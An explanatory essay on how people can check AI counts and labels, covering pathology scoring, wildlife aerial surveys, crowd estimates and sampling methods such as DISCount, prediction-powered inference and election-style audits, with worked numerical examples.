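Seeing an AI's estimate can make pathologists agree more often but be right less often, as an invented example shows. Suppose 18% of a tumour's cells are stained and the cutoff is 20%. Two pathologists estimate the share independently, with no bias and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each is on the right side of the cutoff 69% of the time, and they agree on the side 57% of the time. If an AI then displays 22% and both move their estimates nine tenths of the way towards it, they almost always agree because both estimates are almost always on the wrong side of the cutoff.

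If the AI were right for 69% of tumours, no more often than a pathologist, readers who copied it would always agree with each other but would still be right only 69% of the time. Agreement could therefore rise from 57% to 100% with no gain in accuracy.

Agreement between pathologists still has some value, because patients with the same tumour should get the same treatment whoever reads the slide. But if the pathologists all make the AI's mistake, there is no disagreement that might prompt someone to look again.

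### When the AI has influenced the reference

Doctors use the protein PD-L1 to help decide whether to treat some cancers with immunotherapy. In *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support*, three pathologists each estimated the share of tumour cells with PD-L1 in samples from 63 patients, for a total of 189 scores. If a score differed from the AI's by more than 10 percentage points, the pathologist assessed the sample again.

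The pathologists reviewed 33 scores and changed 27, often giving specific reasons. In 11 cases, for example, they had counted cells stained in the interior, although only membrane staining should be scored. The procedure kept the first answers independent of the AI and limited the extra work to 17% of the scores.

However, the changed scores were not necessarily more accurate. The pathologists reviewed only scores that differed from the AI's, so they missed any mistakes the AI had also made. If researchers use the revised scores as the ground truth, the AI will look more accurate than it is.

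Suppose a pathologist and an AI each get 10 of 100 samples wrong, and make the same mistake on 4 of them, so they disagree on 12. On review, the pathologist corrects all 6 of the mistakes that only they made, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on 3 of the 6 samples where only the AI was wrong. The pathologist's errors fall from 10 to 7. But if the revised scores become the ground truth, the AI appears to be wrong on 3 samples instead of 10.

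A field study with such a reference can show how much time users save and how often they change the AI's answer, but not how often the AI is wrong or how often users accept a wrong figure. To measure those errors, researchers need a reference from people who have not seen the AI's output, for at least some of the images.

Researchers can sometimes check accuracy against a reference that does not depend on anyone's count. *A Thorough Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 study by Choi and colleagues of 802 lung cancer slides, in which AI help improved pathologists' agreement on PD-L1 scores and their prediction of how patients would respond to treatment. The improved prediction is stronger evidence of accuracy than the improved agreement, because a patient's response does not depend on what the AI displayed.

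The label "AI-assisted" does not always mean that a person checked the AI. *Artificial intelligence-detected HER2 strong-positive tumor proportion predicts FISH positivity and treatment response* compares estimates of the share of strongly stained cells with the results of a separate genetic test. Three pathologists estimated the share without AI, and the researchers then combined each estimate with the AI's using the harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. If a pathologist estimated 20% and the AI 8%, the "AI-assisted" share would be 11.4%, just above the 10% cutoff. The study therefore tests a formula for combining two estimates and does not show whether a pathologist would notice a mistake by the AI.

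### Reviewing wildlife photographs

Aerial surveys can produce far more photographs than people can examine. *Drones, cameras, action!* (Carnie, 2026) reports that a drone survey of the Kruger National Park in South Africa took nearly 60 million photographs. Looking at each one for five seconds would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

A common remedy is to use AI to select the photographs people need to see. In 2017, Norouzzadeh and colleagues proposed this for automatic wildlife cameras, with the AI labelling the photographs it was confident about and people labelling the rest. Researchers have since applied AI to large aerial surveys. *Weakly supervised framework for wildlife detection and counting in challenging Arctic environments* (2026) cites a survey of wildlife and livestock in Uganda in which AI reduced the work of interpreting photographs by over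 70%. The University of Queensland's *AI could help endangered birds* (2026) reports that AI can accurately detect birds in drone images 85% faster than people.

These percentages measure savings in work or time, not how many animals the AI missed, how many false ones it marked, or how many of those mistakes people caught. A survey would have to report missed animals and false marks separately, because reviewing only selected photographs corrects one kind of mistake much better than the other.

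In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 photographs, an AI labels 9,000 as empty with high confidence, and people review the other 1,000. They remove every false mark and find all 300 seals in those photographs, but the AI has missed 45 seals in the photographs it labelled empty. The final count is 300 instead of 345, or 13% too low, although the reviewers made no mistakes. They could discover the error only by also checking some of the photographs labelled empty.

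Researchers can also make mistakes when they add up counts from different photographs. *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting* (2026) notes that an animal in the overlap between two aerial images can be counted twice, and that most studies that address this correct it by hand. Surveyors also have to leave out animals outside the strip they are counting. The paper presents an automatic way to identify that strip.

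If each photograph in a long series overlaps the next by a fifth, the sum of the counts will be about 25% too high. A checker who compared each photograph with its count would find every count correct. To catch the error, the checker would have to compare neighbouring photographs or check how the software combines them.

### Counting a march by hand and by AI

Organisers of the 1 July 2019 protest march in Hong Kong put attendance at 550,000, while the police put it at 190,000. In *An integrated framework of mobile crowd estimation*, Chow, Yip and Wong (2023) counted the marchers both by hand and with AI, from bridges at two points on the route.

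At each checkpoint, six or seven volunteers counted for one minute in every five and extrapolated to the time between. The AI, running on tablets, detected people and counted each one who crossed a virtual line. To avoid counting people twice, the researchers asked 500 marchers at the second checkpoint whether they had also passed the first, and 68.2% had. They then estimated the total as:

total = first count + (1 − 0.682) × second count

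The hand count at the second checkpoint stopped early because of a misunderstanding, and the AI became unreliable after dark, so the researchers extended both series with a fitted curve.

| | By hand | By AI | AI compared with hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 202,825 | 198,698 | 2% lower |
| Second checkpoint, until about 7:20 or 7:30 pm | 135,525 | 223,395 | 65% higher |
| Second checkpoint, extended to the end | 190,387 | 288,909 | 52% higher |
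| Estimated total | 263,368 | 290,571 | 10% higher |

The two totals look fairly close, but the counts at the second checkpoint disagree seriously. Those counts have little effect on the totals because the formula multiplies them by only 0.318.

The AI count was not independent of the hand counts either. Every half hour, analysts counted the people in a one-minute video and then used whichever of seven AI settings gave the closest count. At one point, they chose a setting that gave 635 people where the volunteers had counted 600. Choosing settings this way should improve the AI's count, but it makes the match with human counts weaker evidence that the AI is accurate. A fairer test would compare the chosen setting's counts with human counts from other videos.

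Nobody can determine which count at the second checkpoint was more accurate, because the researchers did not record the whole march, partly to protect the marchers' privacy.

Chow and colleagues averaged the hand and AI totals and reported 276,970 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 263,663 to 290,276. The hand total is just below this interval and the AI total is just above it, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

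This precision was enough for the public dispute, because both methods gave about half of the organisers' figure and well over the police's, although the police estimated only the number present at the peak. In 2019, the South China Morning Post's *Inside China Tech* reported the AI's result as 265,000, which is closer to the hand total in the later paper than to its AI total.

### Checking a crowd figure from photographs

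Aerial photographs are easier to recount than a moving march because anyone can return to the same image. In Brazil, a research group has used software to count people at political rallies. For a rally in São Paulo in February 2024, *Estimativa de Público* (Ortellado, Moretto and Siqueira, 2024) reported a count of 45,030 people at 5 pm, with a margin of 5,400 either way. It also estimated a peak of 185,000 at 3 pm, about four times as many. Recounting the 5 pm photographs could confirm the smaller number but would not show whether the larger one was right.

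The group has continued to publish such figures. It estimated a crowd of 18,300 at a rally in Rio de Janeiro, with a margin of 12%, according to Congresso em Foco's *Ato bolsonarista no Rio juntou 18,3 mil pessoas, segundo pesquisa*. It estimated about 20,400 at a 2026 rally in São Paulo, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Right Rallies in 20 Cities as 2026 Race Takes Shape*.

A second count can test whether the stated margins are realistic. Headlines collected in *Ato pró-Bolsonaro reúne 37,6 mil apoiadores na Paulista* give two figures for one rally, 12,400 from the research group and 16,400 from the news site Poder360. A 12% margin on the lower figure allows for at most about 13,900 people. Either at least one count was off by more than 12%, or the two counts were for different moments.

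A checker can also test a crowd figure without counting everyone. When the Munich police reported 250,000 people at a demonstration against the Iranian government, journalists checked the figure in the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran-Demo in München*. They measured the crowd's area on a satellite image as 55,000 to 65,000 square metres. They then counted people in small sections of photographs and found about 2.3 per square metre near the stage. If the whole crowd was that dense, it contained 125,000 to 150,000 people. The police based their figure on experience, not AI, but the same check would work on an AI's count.

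Nobody can judge the total by eye, so the method converts it into a density that people can judge. A crowd of 250,000 on that area would have meant four to five people per square metre, which a statistician who examined the webcam images ruled out. Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* describes one person per square metre as a light crowd, two as dense, and four as so tight that people cannot move without touching.

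The result depends heavily on the density, and crowds usually thin out away from the stage. The statistician called the journalists' estimate robust but rather generous, and said 1.5 people per square metre is a common average for demonstrations. At that density, the same area would hold only 80,000 to 100,000 people. A check like this can therefore show that a figure is double the true number, but not that it is off by 10%.

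## Checking a sample: how many items a person must examine

When journalists tested the Munich police's crowd figure, they counted people in small sections of photographs and scaled up. A checker can test an AI's count the same way and choose the sample so that the result has a known margin of error. Most of the results below are mathematical or come from simulations that reuse existing human labels. They assume a careful checker and do not measure how careful real checkers are.

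### Correcting a total with a few photographs

Suppose an AI has counted the seals in thousands of aerial photographs. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCOUNT*, propose a way to correct the total by recounting only some of them. Software draws photographs at random, giving each a chance proportional to the AI's count for it. A photograph with 40 reported seals is therefore four times as likely to come up as one with ten. A person then counts the seals in the chosen photographs. If g is the AI's count for a photograph, f is the person's count and G is the AI's total for the whole survey, then:

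corrected total = G × average of f/g

The method, DISCount, gives the right total on average even if the AI's counts are inaccurate. For example, an AI reports 60, 30 and 10 seals in three photographs that show 66, 30 and 14. The ratios of true count to reported count are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.4. The software picks the photographs in proportion to the AI's counts, or 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the ratio averages 0.66 + 0.30 + 0.14 = 1.10. Multiplying the AI's total of 100 by 1.10 gives the true total, 110.

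Any single sample will miss the true total by some amount. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratios and n is the number of photographs in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is:

corrected total ± 1.96 × G × σ / √n

Suppose the AI reports 1,000 seals, and a person recounts four photographs and finds that the ratios of their counts to the AI's are 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the corrected total is 1,100 ± 120. Four photographs are too few in practice, because the formula relies on an approximation that holds only for larger samples. A standard correction for small samples would widen the margin to about ±225.

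The number of photographs a person must recount depends on how much the ratios vary, not on how many photographs are in the survey. The table shows the number needed for a given margin of error, expressed as a share of the AI's total.

| Standard deviation of the ratios | Margin of 10% | Margin of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 139 |
| 1.0 | 385 | 1,537 |

If an AI misses a fifth of the seals in every photograph, the true count is always 1.25 times the AI's count, so a person can correct the total after recounting a few photographs. The person must recount far more photographs if the AI is right on average but misses half the seals in some and reports twice the true number in others.

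### Tests on bird roosts and damaged buildings

Perez and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In the first, a detector searched about 20 years of weather radar data from 12 stations for flocks of birds leaving their roosts. In the second, a detector counted buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, in 113 satellite images. Without any checking, the AI's totals were wrong by about 149% for the birds and 136% for the buildings.

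People had already checked or labelled all the images, so the researchers could simulate the sampling 1,000 times and compare each estimate with the full count. DISCount needed about a third as many samples as random selection to bring the average error down to 20%.

Perez and colleagues report a larger saving in labour, ninefold for the birds and twelvefold for the buildings. These figures also include an estimate of the time saved on each image. In an earlier study of photographs, people took 25.5 seconds to draw a box around an object and 9 seconds to verify one. Perez and colleagues therefore assumed that checking a detector's output takes 26% of the time needed to label an image from scratch.

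The threefold saving is better supported than the ninefold or twelvefold one. A person who only checks the AI's boxes will not find objects it missed, so they can never count more than the AI. In the example with 1,000 seals, the person found more seals than the AI in three of the four photographs, so they must have searched for unmarked seals. The 9 seconds do not include the time for this search.

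The reference count for birds may have the same weakness, because people produced it by screening and correcting the detector's output. If they did not search the rest of the radar images, both counts would omit any roost the detector missed.

The confidence intervals were also too narrow. On the bird data, 95% intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time, even in the best version, probably because a few images have extremely high ratios. If an AI reports one seal where there are 50, the ratio is 50, but such a photograph rarely enters the sample because its AI count is so low. Without such photographs, the sampled ratios vary little, which makes the interval too narrow. A manager who needs a firm guarantee should treat the stated margin as a minimum.

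A person can estimate several totals from one sample. Perez and colleagues wanted counts for seven overlapping areas around the worst damage, and drawing 70 images from the whole region gave smaller errors than drawing ten separately for each area. A seal survey could use the same sampled photographs to correct the total for a whole coast and for each stretch of it, although short stretches may contain few or none of them.

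### Photographs in which the AI found nothing

DISCount never samples a photograph with an AI count of zero. If the AI misses every seal in some photographs, those seals will never be counted, and the corrected total will be too low no matter how many other photographs a person recounts.

Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to each count, so that every photograph has some chance of being drawn. This removes the bias, but the estimate can still be poor. In an invented survey, the AI correctly finds one seal in each of 300 photographs and reports none in 9,000 others, 45 of which contain one seal each. The true total is 345. If the software adds 0.01 to every count and draws 100 photographs, it has an 11% chance of drawing at least one of those 45. Otherwise the estimate is about 300. Each overlooked seal in the sample has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100 and raises the estimate by almost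 400.

The estimates average 345 over many repetitions, but no single sample gives a number near 345. A manager can instead randomly sample the apparently empty photographs as a separate group. If a person examines 300 of them and finds no seals, the manager can be 95% confident that at most about 89 of the 9,000, just under 1%, contain any. That is still a wide margin for a survey of 300 seals, so detecting rare omissions takes a lot of work even with a good sampling plan.

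### Choosing images without an AI's count

DISCount builds on an earlier method for cases where images are expensive. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IS-COUNT*, estimate that high-resolution satellite images of the entire United States would cost about $164 million. They therefore use free maps of population or night-time lights to choose which places to buy images of, assuming that brighter or more populated places have more buildings and cars. As in DISCount, they divide each count by the chance of choosing that place.

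With images covering 0.01% of the country, choosing places uniformly at random gave an average error of 7.5% in the estimated number of buildings, and choosing them by the brightness of their night-time lights gave 1.1%. When the researchers used existing labelled images to adjust how strongly the choice depended on brightness, the error fell to 0.6%.

Sampling from a poorly matched map can give a larger error than uniform sampling. For brick kilns in Bangladesh, choosing places by night-time lights without any adjustment gave an error of 7.1%, compared with 4.7% for uniform sampling, which may be because kilns are not where the lights are. Perez and colleagues found that a detector's counts are usually a better guide, since IS-Count needed about 1.6 times as many samples as DISCount in both of their tests. But a detector has to run on every image, so IS-Count is still useful when nobody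 has bought the images yet.

Sampling also cannot correct a mismatch between the question and what is visible in the images. Meng and colleagues found that every method they tried was off by about 46% to 64% when estimating the number of swimming pools in the United States. The researchers suggest that the reference figure includes indoor pools, which a satellite cannot see.

More recent methods use people's early labels to improve later sampling. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) samples images much as DISCount does but retrains the AI after each batch of human labels, so that later samples are based on better predictions. The estimate stays unbiased throughout. *Active Measurement of Two-Point Correlations* (Hamilton, Sheldon and Maji, 2026) extends the idea from estimating totals to measuring how star clusters are spaced within a galaxy.

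Other papers address proportions. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Population Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, present an algorithm for choosing which items to label when the items fall into several classes. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers labelling in several waves, where a researcher can return to items skipped in an earlier wave. These methods could reduce a checker's work further, but choosing items based on earlier results makes the calculation harder to follow. A simple random sample is easier to explain and audit.

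### Correcting a share

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine an AI's labels for many items with a person's labels for a few. Where DISCount multiplies the AI's total by a ratio, prediction-powered inference subtracts the AI's average error:

corrected share = AI's share − average of (AI's label − person's label)

Suppose an AI labels 10,000 seals as dark or pale and reports that 55% are dark. A person labels a random 200 of them and finds six pale seals that the AI had called dark and two dark seals that it had called pale. In the sample, the AI overcounted dark seals by a net four in 200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected share is 53%.

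The margin of error depends on how much the differences between the two sets of labels vary. They are zero for 192 of the 200 seals, so the margin is only about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from just above 50% to just below 56%. If the person had used the same 200 labels without the AI's, the margin would have been about 7 points, far too wide to confirm a majority. (When the AI's labels cover only a sample of the seals in question, the formula has an additional term for that.)

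In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues took over a million galaxy images that volunteers had already labelled and hid most of the labels. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, prediction-powered inference needed 189 human labels, compared with 449 for a method that ignored the AI. To show that part of the Amazon had lost forest, it needed 21 labels instead of 35. Treating the AI's labels as correct gave intervals that missed the true value in every application they tried.

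An inaccurate AI can increase the number of items a person must label. When the researchers replaced their forest model with a simpler one, they needed 40 human labels, five more than without AI. At a true share of 50%, an AI that errs equally often in both directions helps only if it mislabels fewer than 25% of items. At a share of 10%, the limit is about 9.5%, because there is less variation for the AI to explain.

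*PPI++* (2023) gives the AI's labels a weight chosen from the data. If the labels are poor, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. According to the paper's theory and experiments, the estimate is essentially never worse than one that ignores the AI.

### Confirming a majority with new labels

A checker who wants to confirm "most are dark" may need only enough evidence that more than half the seals are dark, not a precise estimate of the share. One way is to pick seals at random, label them without using the AI's labels, and accept the claim if the dark share of the sample exceeds some cutoff.

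If the colony is evenly split, the sample must exceed the cutoff at most 5% of the time (a one-sided error of 5%). If the reported majority is real, the sample must exceed it at least 80% of the time (a power of 80%).

With an evenly split colony and a sample of 615 seals, the dark share of the sample has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. A cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, or 53.3%, keeps the error at 5%. If 55% of the colony is dark, the cutoff lies 0.84 standard deviations below the true share, and the sample exceeds it 80% of the time. For any majority share p, the sample size is:

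n = ( (0.822 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

This is a version of the classical formula that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) takes as its starting point. If the colony is much larger than the sample, it gives a sample of about 150 seals for a 60% majority, 615 for 55% and 3,860 for 52%. Halving the majority's lead quadruples the number of seals to check. At three seconds per seal, checking a 60% majority takes under eight minutes, and checking a 52% majority takes over three hours.

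### Confirming a majority item by item

An item-by-item check needs far fewer seals because it uses the AI's labels. If the AI reports that 55% of the seals are dark but the true share is 50% or less, at least 5% of its labels must be wrong. A random sample of n labels would then contain no error with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59, this is just under 5%. A checker who compares 59 labels with their own and finds no disagreement can therefore confirm the majority with the same 5% limit on error. In general:

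n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (p − 0.5))

| Share the AI reports | New labels | Item by item, no errors | Item by item, only seals labelled dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 29 | 17 |
| 55% | 615 | 59 | 32 |
| 52% | 3,860 | 149 | 77 |

The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation, so the corresponding confidence interval contains the true value at least as often as stated. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), which tests how reliably an AI detects objects, uses this interval for the same reason.

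The two checks differ so much because the share of dark seals in a newly labeled sample varies by chance, even if the AI is perfect. If 55% of a colony's seals are dark, a sample might contain 60% or 48%, and a person must label many seals to average this out. In an item-by-item check, results vary only because of the AI's mistakes, so if it makes none, the checker will find none in any sample.

The last column applies when the checker examines only the seals labelled dark. The checker can ignore the pale ones because only a seal wrongly labelled as dark can make the dark majority look larger than it is. If the AI labels 55 in every 100 seals as dark and the majority is false, at least five of those 55 labels are wrong, or one in 11. Errors are therefore more concentrated among the dark labels than among all the labels.

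### What an item-by-item check assumes

These small samples are enough only if the checker finds no errors. An AI that gets 1% of labels wrong would easily get a 55% majority right, but it would pass a check of 59 labels only about 55% of the time. A larger sample can allow for some errors. This AI would pass 76% of the time if the checker examined 93 labels and allowed one error, and 87% of the time if the checker examined 124 and allowed two. Both plans keep the 5% limit, and 124 labels are still only about a fifth of 615. But the checker has to choose the plan in advance. Examining another 34 labels after finding an error among the first 59 gives the AI a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of accepting a false majority above 5%.

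An item-by-item check counts errors without letting them cancel out, so it may reject a correct majority if the AI makes many mistakes in both directions. Prediction-powered inference lets opposite errors cancel. Chen and colleagues show that, as a rule of thumb, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the AI's labels and the true ones. If an AI mislabels 5% of dark seals and 5% of pale ones, the squared correlation is about 0.81, so the 615 labels needed for a 55% majority fall to about 120. If it mislabels 10% of each, about 220 are needed.

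The sample must also be random. The AI will probably have labelled the largest and most visible seals correctly, so a checker who picks those will miss the errors elsewhere. Software should choose the seals, and the checker should not skip difficult ones.

Finally, the AI must have marked every seal, since a sample from its marks cannot include the ones it overlooked. The check still works if the AI missed a few, as long as the checker allows for them. Suppose the AI marks 10,000 seals and reports 5,500 dark and 4,500 pale, a lead of 1,000. If it overlooked at most 200 seals, they could all be pale, so the true lead could be as little as 800 even if every label is correct. Then 400 wrong labels, or 4%, would be enough to create a false majority, and the checker needs 74 correct labels instead of 59.

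To find out how many seals the AI has overlooked, the checker has to search unmarked parts of the photographs. Anirudh and Turaga (2014), in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, suggest a shortcut from the testing of blood samples, where a laboratory mixes several samples and tests them together. They cut the unmarked area into patches, blend several patches into one picture and ask a person whether it shows the object. If a blended picture contains s patches and a person finds the object in n of T pictures, the estimated share of patches with an overlooked object is:

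1 − (1 − n/T)^(1/s)

If the person sees a seal in five of 100 pictures, each blended from two patches, about 2.5% of patches contain one. Blending patches saves time when omissions are rare. However, a half-hidden seal is presumably harder to see in a blend of two photographs than in one, so the estimate could be too low for the seals that an AI tends to miss.

### The same contrast in election audits

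Election officials face a similar problem when a machine scans paper ballots and reports a winner, and they want to confirm the result without counting every ballot by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, they read a random sample of the ballots and keep adding to it until the evidence is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit, written α, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

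In a ballot-polling audit, officials read the paper ballots and ignore the machine's record of each one, as a checker does when labelling seals afresh. In a common version, they keep a running score that starts at 1. If the machine reports that the winner got 55% of the votes in a two-candidate race, they multiply the score by 1.1 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser. They confirm the result when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit (α) of 5%.

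If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the score has no tendency to rise and at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported result is right, the score rises slowly. With a margin m, the winner's lead as a share of all votes, the average number of ballots is:

ballot polling: n ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / m²

In a ballot-comparison audit, officials compare each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of that same ballot, which is an item-by-item check. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so a wrong result requires the machine to have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. If the officials find no errors, the number of ballots they need is:

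ballot comparison: n ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / m

Practical versions add about 4% so that the audit can tolerate an occasional error. With a risk limit of 5% and a margin of ten percentage points, a polling audit takes about 600 ballots on average and a comparison audit about 60. These figures are close to the 615 and 59 for a 55% seal majority. With a margin of one point, polling takes about 60,000 ballots and comparison about 600.

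In Georgia's 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden's final lead was 11,779 votes out of about five million, a margin of 0.24%. With a risk limit of 10%, the formula for ballot polling gives a sample of about 830,000 ballots. For the audit, state officials counted all five million by hand and confirmed that Biden had won. If they had been able to match each paper ballot to its machine record, they would have needed to check about 2,000 ballots, provided the comparison found no errors.

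The hand count also turned up roughly 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that the original count had left out. A sample drawn only from the machine's records could not have included them. Election officials can guard against this by listing how many paper ballots each box holds, without using the scanners, and drawing the sample from that list. A seal survey has no such list, so its checkers have to search the photographs for missed seals.

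### When the checker makes mistakes

All these guarantees assume that the person answers correctly. In an item-by-item check, the guarantee is weaker if the person accepts wrong labels. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people accepted 35% of an AI's wrong labels when they could see the labels. A checker who did the same with single seals would notice only 65% of the wrong labels. If 5% of the AI's labels were wrong, a check of 59 labels would then pass a false majority 14% of the time instead of 5%. To restore the 5% limit, the person would have to check 91 labels. Hiding the AI's label until the checker has recorded their own is probably a better remedy, since it requires no extra labels.

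False rejections can make the check useless, although they do not make it less safe. If the checker wrongly disputes 2% of correct labels, an AI that labels every seal correctly fails the check of 59 labels about 70% of the time. A second person can settle each disputed seal without knowing which label came from the AI.

If a manager knows how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI answers, gives one that applies to any accept-or-reject check. If r is the share of labels that the checker accepts, s is the chance of accepting a correct label and a is the chance of accepting a wrong one, then:

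share of correct labels = (r − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct labels (s) and 20% of wrong ones (a), and accepts 94.1% of the AI's labels overall. The corrected estimate is (0.941 − 0.20)/(0.98 − 0.20), so 95% of the labels are correct. The correction multiplies the variance by 1/(s − a)², here about 1.64, so the manager needs 64% more labels for the same precision. Planted correct labels can be used to estimate s, and planted errors to estimate a, but errors in these estimates add further uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the checker is equally reliable on all the seals.

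When a checker labels seals from scratch, the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. If the checker mislabels 5% of dark seals and 5% of pale ones, an evenly split colony still looks evenly split, so the 5% limit on false confirmations holds. A 55% majority looks like 54.5%, and confirming it takes about 760 labels instead of 615. But if the checker mislabels 10% of pale seals as dark and makes no other mistakes, an evenly split colony looks 55% dark. A sample of 615 would then confirm the false majority about 80% of the time, and a larger sample would do so more often.

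The same is true of totals. If a checker overlooks 5% of the seals in every photograph, DISCount's corrected total will be 5% too low, and recounting more photographs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A counting rule can also cause such a bias. In Meng and colleagues' study, people counted slightly fewer buildings than the reference data contained. They were told to count a building only if more than 80% of it was inside the image, whereas the reference data included every building whose centre was inside. Across many small images, a rule like this leaves some buildings that cross a border uncounted, because no image contains more than 80% of them.

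Mistakes that the checker shares with the AI are the hardest to deal with. If both label wet pale seals as dark, an item-by-item check won't reveal the error, whether the sample has 59 seals or 5,900. Finding it would require some reference labels from a better source, such as a closer photograph or an observer on the beach who can see which animals are wet.
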